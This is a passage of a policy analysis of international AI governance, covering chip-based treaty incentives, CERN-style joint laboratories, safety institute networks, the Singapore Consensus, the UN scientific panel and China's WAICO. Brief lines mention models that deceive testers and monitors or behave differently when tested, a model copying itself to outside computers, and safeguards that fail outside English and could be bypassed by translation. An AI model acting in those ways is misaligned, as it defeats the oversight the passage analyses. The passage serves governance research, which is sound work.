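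AI resembles the harder version of the game, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it, and experts disagree about whether that will happen at all. Governments can write a threshold into law, as the EU did for compute, but slightly exceeding it won't in itself cause a disaster. Fear of AI alone is therefore unlikely to make countries comply with a treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about climate change and suggest trade restrictions as one alternative.

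### Chips as the new CFCs

The closest AI equivalent to a CFC is the advanced chip that developers use to train and run their models. Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines that print their finest patterns. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. If the governments of these places agreed, they could deny countries outside the treaty most of the world's best AI chips. Such a treaty would be easier to start than the one in the ten-country example, where a penalty worked only after half the world had joined.

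Advanced chips are also much harder to make than CFCs, which any competent chemical industry can produce. But a ban on selling chips to outsiders would leave two large gaps. A company can rent chips in another country over the internet, so the ban would have to cover computing services too. Outsiders would also keep the chips they already have, which would lose value as better ones appear but remain useful for years.

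The larger difficulty is that the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, so the threat of this penalty gives China no further reason to join. Members would have to offer China chips in return for joining, which would be risky because China could then leave the treaty and keep the chips. If the restrictions continued, China could also improve its own chips, which would weaken the threat against other countries.

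Trade limits are a more promising way to influence countries that have no frontier developer but could host one. A government that wants data centres needs foreign chips, and losing them would do it more harm than accepting inspections. Supplier countries would lose sales by cutting off such a country, but they would have the same reason to do it as with CFCs. If they restrict dangerous training at home and keep selling chips to a country that doesn't, the training can move there.

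AI meets the other two conditions for Montreal's success poorly. CFCs had substitutes that cooled a refrigerator about as well, but no known substitute for a more capable AI model offers the same economic and military benefits without the dangers. Companies can use older or more specialised models for many tasks, but a country that relies on them while its rivals advance may fall behind. Safety research could eventually supply a substitute by finding a way to build very capable systems that people can control. A treaty would then be much easier to agree, because countries would have to give up less.

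Scientists could also measure the ozone loss that CFCs caused, and they can still check the air for chemicals that members don't report. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) describes how monitoring stations detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The method isn't perfect, as members are still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, another gas, than their reports imply. But a secret training run leaves no trace in the air, so inspectors would have to look for the chips, the buildings and the electricity, and could still not be sure what the chips were doing.

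### What an AI fund would pay for

Much of what the Multilateral Fund buys has a plausible equivalent in AI. A fund could pay poorer countries to:

- set up a national office that keeps a register of large computing clusters and reports serious incidents
- train customs officers to detect smuggled chips
- protect data centres against the theft of model weights
- switch public services to models that have passed safety tests, when those cost more

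This would be cheap. If an office of 20 people costs $2 million a year, offices in 100 countries would cost $200 million. That is slightly more than the $175 million a year that rich countries agreed to pay into the Multilateral Fund for 2024 to 2026, and about as much as all governments spent on AI safety in 2025. The offices would also help with the weakest-link problem, since a developer looking for a country with no rules would find fewer.

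A fund could not pay a major power to give up frontier AI. If a country with a $20 trillion economy expected the technology to add just 1% to its output, compensation would cost $200 billion a year, more than 1,000 times what the ozone fund's donors agreed to pay. The donors would also be paying a military rival, which few parliaments would accept. For the United States and China to agree to a treaty, each would have to value the other's restraint more than its own freedom to continue.

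## A joint international laboratory

The Montreal Protocol made countries give something up. Countries can also cooperate by building something together, and several proposals for doing this with AI take CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for three different institutions:

- Safety laboratory: it studies how to make AI safe, mostly using models that others have built.
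- Public frontier laboratory: it also trains frontier models of its own.
- Monopoly project: it is the only place where its member countries allow the most dangerous work, such as training the largest models.

A safety laboratory would cost the least, but it would need the companies' permission to study their best models, as Britain's institute does. A public frontier laboratory would cost tens of billions of euros and have its own models to study. A monopoly project could end the race between developers in its member countries, but only if governments stopped private companies from competing with it.

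### How CERN works

CERN began in 1954 with twelve member countries and now has about 25. Its budget is roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs (€1.4 billion) a year. Members pay in proportion to their national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, covers about a fifth. Each country has one vote on the governing council, regardless of how much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though members usually try to agree.

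CERN builds and runs its particle accelerators. Universities and institutes from many countries help build and pay for the detectors, and send thousands of scientists to use them. CERN's founding treaty bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available.

Anyone can use published physics without paying for it, yet governments have paid for CERN for 70 years. One reason is that members also get things that outsiders mostly don't, such as industrial contracts, staff jobs and a say in which machines to build. In economic terms, these benefits are a club good that helps fund a public good, the published research. Members also lose almost nothing by publishing particle physics, because it has little immediate commercial or military value. They would probably lose much more by publishing AI research, which has more of both.

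An AI laboratory would also have to replace its equipment more often than CERN does. CERN expects its next collider to cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, with most of the money coming from its regular budget, and its council will consider the project around 2028. CERN can spread the payments because a collider serves physicists for decades, whereas AI chips are out of date within about five years.

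### A European plan

The most detailed proposal for a public frontier laboratory comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, estimated in 2024 that it would cost €31.5 billion over three years:

| Item | Cost over three years (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia "superchips", each containing two AI chips | 13.0 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
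| Connections between the chips | 5.0 |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Maintenance and administration | 1.0 |

That is €10.5 billion a year, seven to eight times CERN's budget. Juijn and colleagues thought this funding would make the laboratory competitive with the leading companies by 2026. But OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 is $50 billion, more than the laboratory's entire three-year budget of about $36 billion.

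Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to run between three and ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematical proofs of safety, rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. It would still train large models, partly to gain experience and partly because such models have commercial value.

A second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), describes how countries would run the laboratory. The founders would be EU members and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would send a political representative to the board, with votes partly weighted by how much the country had invested. There is a good reason to depart from CERN's rule of equal votes. If Germany paid €2.1 billion a year, a fifth of €10.5 billion, it would be unlikely to accept the same vote as a country that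 paid €20 million.

The laboratory would have two levels of security. Universities across Europe could take part in less sensitive research, while in-house teams did the dangerous work at a guarded site. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory publish its early models for anyone to use, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed on secret technology.

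### An American-led partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start as a public frontier laboratory and could grow into a monopoly project. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one large cluster and train a frontier model on it. If that went well, they would repeat the process on a larger scale every year or two. Later, chip makers could sell their newest chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership. Companies could still build products on its models and use older chips, but couldn't train rival models of the same size.

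| | European plan | American-led partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Members | EU countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada and other close partners | The United States and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 |
| Who decides | A board of all full members | Mainly the US government, after consulting the others |
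| Where the chips are | One to five sites in member countries | The United States |

Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and some depend on allies having more influence than the plan gives them. For example, Belfield argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack because allies would be hard to persuade in secret. But if the US government makes the decisions and houses the chips, it may not need to persuade them.

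Allies have some leverage because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the chips. Allies could threaten to leave, or to build a laboratory of their own. Belfield doubts the second threat because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

### What Europe has funded

By December 2026 no group of governments had funded a laboratory on the scale of either plan. The closest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

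Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the total at just over €1 billion and says work should start in the second quarter of 2027. Paperjam's *IA* notes that the governments had not yet settled what each would contribute.

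If the €1 billion also covers five years, EFAI will have about €200 million a year, 2% of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI, puts its computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously. Its main purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI, rather than to research safety.

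Germany has its own €125 million programme to create frontier laboratories in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND, the agency in charge, hopes the programme will create three.

The EU is spending far more on data centres. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together they would hold 220,000 to 600,000 AI chips, based on the range for each site in E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would have 400,000.

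Europe may soon have the computing power for a CERN for AI but not the laboratory. Industry groups will build the gigafactories, and no joint research team will have first claim on them. Hoos and Irgens complain in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the institution that researchers have requested for nearly a decade. They lead a network of European AI laboratories whose members could benefit from such an institution, but they are right that the initiatives differ from what researchers requested.

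### What a joint laboratory would add

Supporters argue that frontier research needs equipment no university can afford, which is true of training the largest models. Belfield put the cost of a training run in 2024 at between $10 million and $100 million, and the cluster typically costs about ten times as much. But much safety research studies models that already exist, which takes far fewer chips. The argument is therefore stronger for a public frontier laboratory than for a safety laboratory.

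It may not support even that for long. The Good Lobby estimates that the four largest American cloud companies will make roughly $725 billion in capital investments in 2026, about 60 times the yearly cost of the European plan. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer won't necessarily win, since the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively modest resources. That is a fair reply to defeatism, but it also suggests that a good team could manage with much less than €31.5 billion.

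A second argument is that public researchers could study what companies neglect. Juijn and colleagues say that companies mostly copy one another and avoid research that may well fail. A laboratory that doesn't have to sell anything can take more risks and publish results that embarrass the industry. Its independence depends on who funds it. Private partners will provide about four fifths of EFAI's money, while OpenAI provides a fifth of the money for Britain's Alignment Project. Petropoulos and colleagues would also accept company money, but would limit companies to an advisory role.

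Supporters also say that all members would share the results. Members would share published safety methods as they share research at CERN, and outsiders would benefit too. Sharing of powerful models would become more limited as they improve, because the European plan would restrict access to the most dangerous ones. A country might then pay for years and still be able to use the best model only on the laboratory's terms.

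### Bargaining, pay and theft

Countries that help fund a laboratory also want a share of its jobs and contracts. Juijn and colleagues warn against spreading the chips across all the members, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data very quickly. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. If training took 2.3 times as long, €13 billion of chips would do the work of less than €6 billion of chips in one place.

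The gigafactories suggest that this worry is justified. The Commission first planned up to five, but raised the number to seven after strong interest from EU countries and industry. The first site should also open only about three and a half years after the gigafactories were promised. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, and the Council of the EU changed the law to allow them in January 2026. The Commission should choose the winners by early 2027, and construction will take another 18 months.

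An earlier Franco-German plan for a frontier laboratory, which looks like the forerunner of EFAI, had similar trouble. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the governments meant to launch it in early 2026 but in February still had not agreed on its funding, location or leadership.

Petropoulos and colleagues would keep politicians out of daily decisions and use the less sensitive programmes to spread benefits around Europe. This could satisfy smaller members without splitting up the main cluster. They take the European Space Agency as a model because its director, not its member states, runs its operations. But the agency also distributes contracts roughly in proportion to what each country pays, a kind of bargain that raises costs.

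High salaries for top researchers would be easier to fund than to defend politically. Juijn and colleagues note that companies such as Google DeepMind have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares. Paying 100 leading scientists €5 million each would cost €500 million a year, about 5% of the laboratory's budget, but voters might object to public salaries of that size. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to be a "joint undertaking", a kind of EU partnership with industry, which they say could act like a start-up. Existing joint undertakings generally follow EU pay scales, so this one would need an exemption to pay that much. The supporters' better argument may be that researchers also want access to chips, and a laboratory with 400,000 of them would attract people a university could not.

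Theft is a harder problem, because every new member brings more people who could leak a model or have it stolen from them. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which no AI company had reached level three in 2024. Keeping out a hostile government requires level four or five. At those levels, staff may have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and let officials examine their finances, which would drive some of them away. A single guarded site is easier to protect than several companies, but a thief who got into a monopoly project could steal the best model in the world.

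### Another competitor

The most serious objection is that a laboratory founded for safety could speed up the race to develop AI. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted AI to benefit everyone, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. Both are now leading frontier developers. Ministers would still want results from a public laboratory, even though it would have no shareholders. Juijn and colleagues promise that a CERN for AI can "put the EU back on the map".

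They reply that the laboratory would look for new kinds of AI that people can trust, rather than build larger versions of the existing kind. Petropoulos and colleagues add that strict safety rules at a public laboratory could set an example for companies. The first reply is stronger, but it doesn't solve the problem of capability spillover, because more reliable AI would probably also be more capable. Even EFAI, which is much too small to compete in training large models, could speed up AI progress in this way.

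Belfield answers that an alliance with a clear lead would have time to be careful, and that absorbing its rivals would leave fewer developers to race. This could work among the members, but it would not slow China, which might speed up in response. Unlike a safety laboratory, a monopoly project would therefore need some agreement with China on limits and inspections.

### Renting compute instead

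Governments could also rent chips for researchers who stay at their own universities. The EU already shares computers in a similar way through its supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, which had about 30,000 AI chips in January 2026 and had given computing time to 2,334 projects (Axner, 2026). When von der Leyen announced the gigafactories, Kimmo Koski, the head of Finland's national computing centre, said the EU should make the most of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel" (Research Professional News, *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, 2025).

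Whether renting chips is cheaper than buying them depends on how much compute researchers need. Excluding staff, the European plan costs €27 billion. If its 400,000 chips were in use 80% of the time for three years, an hour's use of one chip would cost about €3.20. Over five years, it would cost about €2.05. If a chip rents for €3 an hour, which is a rough assumption, buying saves money when the chips stay in use at that rate for more than about three years. If researchers used them half as much, renting would be cheaper even over five years. Juijn and colleagues reply that the laboratory could rent out its spare chips, and that relying on foreign cloud companies would be a security risk.

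Most safety researchers need much less. At €3 per chip per hour, €1 billion a year would keep 38,000 chips running all year, or 76 for each of 500 research groups. That is less than a tenth of the yearly cost of the European plan. Funding could start within months, and each group could pursue a different idea.

A grant-funded group with 76 chips can't test whether a safety method still works during the training of a very large model, and companies won't give 500 universities their unreleased models. A safety laboratory could do both kinds of work if companies gave it secure access to their models. With 500 staff at €500,000 each and 20,000 rented chips, it would cost about €800 million a year, a little over half of CERN's budget. Governments that mainly want safety would probably do best to fund grants first and add such a laboratory once they can guarantee it this access. A public frontier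 laboratory makes more sense for governments that also want an AI industry of their own, and they should pay for most of it from their industrial budgets.

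## Shared science: national institutes, research agendas and the United Nations

A joint laboratory needs a large budget and an agreement on where to build it. Governments can cooperate more cheaply by comparing their tests of AI models, agreeing on research priorities and summarising the evidence. Such efforts are easy to join because no member has to give anything up. For the same reason, a government or company that dislikes the conclusions can ignore them.

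### The network of national institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

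The change fits a wider American move away from the word "safety". The United States renamed its own institute and then the institute's group of outside partners, which NIST says will now focus on AI innovation and adoption. According to NIST (2026), the American institute intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and for high standards of measurement. The network's new name describes its work accurately, but measuring a danger doesn't reduce it. For example, an institute can report how much a model helps hackers without saying whether a company should release the model.

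The members have run several joint tests. In one, they gave two models the same requests in ten languages and found the safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. Someone testing only in English might miss this gap, which an attacker could exploit with just a translation program. In a later exercise, they examined whether AI agents leak private data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, rather than to rank them.

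In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside testers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the guidance, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%, while one who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 65%. Without a common method, two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

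Pairs of close allies can go further than the whole network. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will work on compatible security standards and exchange information about new capabilities and risks. Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, without committing to either. The announcement included no new money. The arrangement is still useful, because a warning about an unreleased model may be too sensitive to share with all ten members of the network.

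### A common summary of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 33 governments backed it, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can manage them, but doesn't recommend policies. The report is a public good, so even a small ministry can use it instead of paying for its own review.

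In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should study next. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several national institutes. A committee of eight drafted a statement of the priorities from existing research agendas and revised it after participants commented. Everyone took part as an individual, so the statement doesn't commit any company or government.

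Song and colleagues divide safety research into three areas:

- Risk assessment: measuring how likely and how severe a harm is.
- Development: specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking that it does.
- Control: monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

Each layer is meant to catch failures the others miss. If three independent layers each missed one danger in ten, one in 1,000 would get past all three. Real layers are not fully independent, because a model that can deceive its testers may also deceive its monitors.

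Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the new edition:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | More than 100 people from 11 countries | More than 100 people from 13 countries |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Additions | | Priorities for each policy area; a companion report on managing AI agents |

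Societal resilience means preparing society for failures that developers don't prevent, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. In 2025 it was a small part of the research area "control". Bengio and colleagues made it a main area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also gave more weight to models with downloadable weights, whose safeguards users can remove, and to models that behave differently when they detect a test.

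Sorting the priorities by policy area makes them more useful to governments. The science on AI-generated images of child abuse is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common safeguards. For loss of control, researchers still need tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested. A ministry with £10 million might therefore spend it on enforcement if it were tackling child abuse images, but on research if it were tackling loss of control.

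Neither edition comes with funding. Bengio and colleagues hope that their work will "inform research funding", but funders are free to ignore the list. The list is also long, probably because a hundred experts can more easily agree to add a topic than to drop one, so a government that can afford only a few projects still has to make the hardest choices about what to fund itself.

### What rivals can afford to share

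The Singapore Consensus argues that sharing some safety work is in each developer's interest, even among competitors, because the work gives its owner little competitive edge and protects everyone. Song and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards. Their examples for AI include thresholds for unacceptable risk, risk-management standards and some methods of verification and testing.

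The comparison with aviation holds in some respects. A plane crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and a disaster caused by one company's AI could bring strict rules for the whole industry. But a less serious failure might just send customers to a rival. Governments also certify aircraft and investigate accidents, so aviation safety doesn't depend on goodwill alone. A manufacturer that must disclose a fault anyway loses little by cooperating.

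The 2026 edition limits the argument to work outside "sensitive intellectual property", an exception that could cover much of the field:

| Kind of work | Can rivals share it? |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds and general testing methods | Yes. Rivals gain little, and common methods save money |
| Reports of incidents | Mostly. Others can avoid the same failure, but the report may embarrass the company |
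| Test questions about weapons, and ways around safeguards | Only with trusted institutes, because publication would help attackers |
| Training methods that make models more reliable | Often not, because they also make a better product |
| Monitoring tools built around one model's inner workings | Often not, because they reveal how the model works |

In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about how testers work, but makes a similar exception for data on weapons and cyberattacks, which it would withhold, according to AISI.

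Even sharing test results can fail the Consensus's standard when the two countries are the United States and China, because a detailed result on a model's hacking skills is also intelligence about what a rival's cyber forces could do. The safest subjects for them to work on together are probably ones that help both defend against third parties, such as methods for detecting AI-assisted attacks by criminals.

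### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel to assess the evidence about AI and an annual dialogue where governments discuss what to do about it. The panel must present its findings at every dialogue. It may assess only existing research on non-military uses of AI and may not prescribe policies. Excluding military uses leaves out one of the main reasons for racing to develop AI.

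The panel has 40 members, whose three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Such a panel need not cost much, because its members have other jobs. A guess of 20 support staff at $200,000 each would put the cost at $4 million a year.

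The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It describes the dilemma that governments need evidence to act, but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

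The UN secretary-general selected the panel's members, and the General Assembly approved them. Governments' approval gives the panel's findings political weight, but the need for it could also make them blander. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel's annual reporting is also slow by the standards of AI, though much faster than that of the obvious model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which takes more than five years over each full assessment.

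The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the governments' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted governance based on human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China didn't mention human rights. Few governments suggested where the world should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. The governments came closest to agreement on access to the technology.

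The chairs of the second dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, have a harder task. The UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Even if they succeed, the result would be a list of priorities, not a set of rules. It will feed into a review of the UN's digital policy in September 2027.

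The United States has opposed a strong UN role. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the country rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The United States also voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned about AI risk after President Trump had played it down, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

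The American objection is a weak reason to oppose a panel that can only summarise research. It would be reasonable if the UN were about to regulate AI, since most UN members have no frontier developer and little expertise. The opposition still does damage, because American companies hold the most important evidence about new models, and a panel that their government distrusts will find it harder to get that evidence.

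### China's organisation

China proposed its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Iran and Vietnam were among the countries that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

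WAICO's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but its leadership and rules were still unsettled after the signing, so it is hard to say how much safety work it will do. China's clearest offer so far is 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries (Tsinghua CISS, *From Shanghai to the World*, 2026). If each place costs $10,000, which is a guess, the total would be $50 million. That would be a cheap way for China to build goodwill, and some of the trainees may later run their countries' AI offices.

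WAICO could help or hinder safety. It gives countries outside the network of institutes a place to learn about AI governance, and China could use it to spread good testing methods. But if the network and WAICO adopt different standards, a developer could choose the easier set. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support may make it easier to connect WAICO to the UN's work.

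### Money for poorer countries

The largest funding proposal also concerned access to AI. In February 2026 Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. The United Nations said the fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. Guterres said the sum was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

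The $3 billion is a target, not the amount pledged. In July Guterres was still preparing recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training centres for a related UN network, but nominating a centre is easier than giving money to a fund that somebody else controls.

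Even the full $3 billion, divided among the 134 developing countries that negotiate together at the UN, would come to only about $22 million each. At roughly $30,000 per advanced chip, the price used earlier, each country could buy about 750 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The money would be better spent on shared regional computing centres.

Almost none of the proposed spending is for safety, though some could help indirectly by training engineers who can test the AI systems their country imports. Reserving even 5% of the fund for safety, or $150 million, could pay for 75 of the national AI offices suggested earlier for a year.

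Poorer countries could also be offered computing power in return for registering large clusters and reporting serious incidents. Many of them care more about schools and hospitals than about losing control of frontier AI, and they have no reason to pay for rules against risks that mainly worry richer countries. Access to computing power would give them an immediate benefit from joining. Guterres's 2025 report on financing suggests releasing grants only when a country achieves agreed results, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Those results could include opening such an office.

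The report's other ideas show how hard it is to raise money without requiring anyone to pay. They include donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, loans alongside development banks, debt relief in return for AI training, and bonds that let the fund spend future pledges now. The bonds depend on donors keeping their promises, and debt relief on creditors being willing to lose money. A poor country has to repay a loan even if the data centre it funds fails.

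Voluntary contributions fall short partly because of free riding and partly because many governments prefer to run their own programmes and take the credit. The ozone treaty's fund partly avoids these problems by dividing the bill according to the UN scale of assessments. On that scale, the United States would owe 22% of $3 billion, or $660 million, and China about $600 million. If the United States refused to pay, everyone else's share would have to rise by 28%. Conditional pledges might work better, for instance if Japan and Germany promised to contribute only after others had pledged $1 billion.

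### One plan for a stronger system

Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, set out one of the more detailed plans for joining these efforts together. They wrote it in November 2025 for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Most of the contributors work at Chinese institutions. They want a platform under the UN General Assembly that would coordinate existing bodies, set standards and, through later treaties, gradually create duties for member states. Each part copies something that already exists:

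| Task for AI | Existing model |
|---|---|
| Check what countries report about their most capable models | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Assess the science and predict risks | IPCC |
| Settle disputes and review national policies | World Trade Organization |
| Report emergencies and respond quickly | World Health Organization |
| Set technical standards and investigate accidents | International Civil Aviation Organization and International Maritime Organization |
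| Pay for development in poorer countries | Global Environment Facility and World Bank |

The boldest proposal is an emergency procedure that would let countries jointly suspend dangerous research, stop a model's deployment or cut off its funding. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how this would work against a country that refuses. For enforcement, they rely mostly on publishing assessments that would damage a country's reputation. That might influence a small country that needs foreign investment, but it would hardly stop a major power that expected AI to give it a military lead.

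These institutional models also have weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods, but nobody can yet inspect an AI model and be sure what it will do. The Global Environment Facility depends on rich countries' voluntary contributions, so an AI fund built like it would have the same problem as the one Guterres proposed. The plan also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which are mainly American policies, so it will be harder to win support for it in Washington.

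Its case for including more countries is stronger. Zeng and colleagues cite a UN finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven took part in all of them. A rule that left out 118 countries would leave developers many places to move to.

### What knowledge achieves without obligation

Shared science helps most when governments and companies already want to act but don't know how, or would waste money by acting separately. If ten institutes each spent $2 million testing the same model, the total would be $20 million. Two institutes could test it for $4 million, check each other's results and send them to the other eight, leaving $16 million for untested models.

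Knowledge can also make cooperation easier by reducing uncertainty. In the Magdeburg experiment, groups found it easier to cooperate when they knew the threshold for disaster. The UN panel can't discover an exact threshold for AI, and perhaps none exists. But if American and Chinese scientists agreed that a particular test result was a warning sign, their governments would find it harder to dismiss that result as the other side's propaganda.

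In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that openness about plans could considerably improve coordination even without legal commitments. Companies, cloud providers and governments would each give a public authority a plan for specified emergencies. A company might say that if one of its models copied itself to outside computers, it would warn cloud providers within an hour. The authority could then notice, before an emergency, that no cloud provider had a plan for receiving the warning. Closing that gap would take few resources.

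Such a registry works when everyone wants to stop the same emergency. It is less effective when a company would have to give up revenue or a country would have to give up its lead, because they can easily abandon a published plan under pressure. Mengesha therefore suggests requiring companies to deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised, which would make the scheme no longer purely voluntary.

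Bengio and colleagues note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Laws can give them those reasons, and shared science can make the laws more precise. If the network's guidance comes to define the state-of-the-art testing that the EU's AI Act requires, the AI Office could fine a developer in California for ignoring advice that the American institute helped to write.

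## The United States and China: can the leading rivals limit development together?

American and Chinese companies make the world's most powerful AI models, so an international limit on development would achieve little without both countries. They share few forums where they could negotiate one. China isn't in the network of national AI institutes, and the United States hasn't joined WAICO. But in September 2026 the two governments set up direct talks.

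### The dialogue and the warning channel

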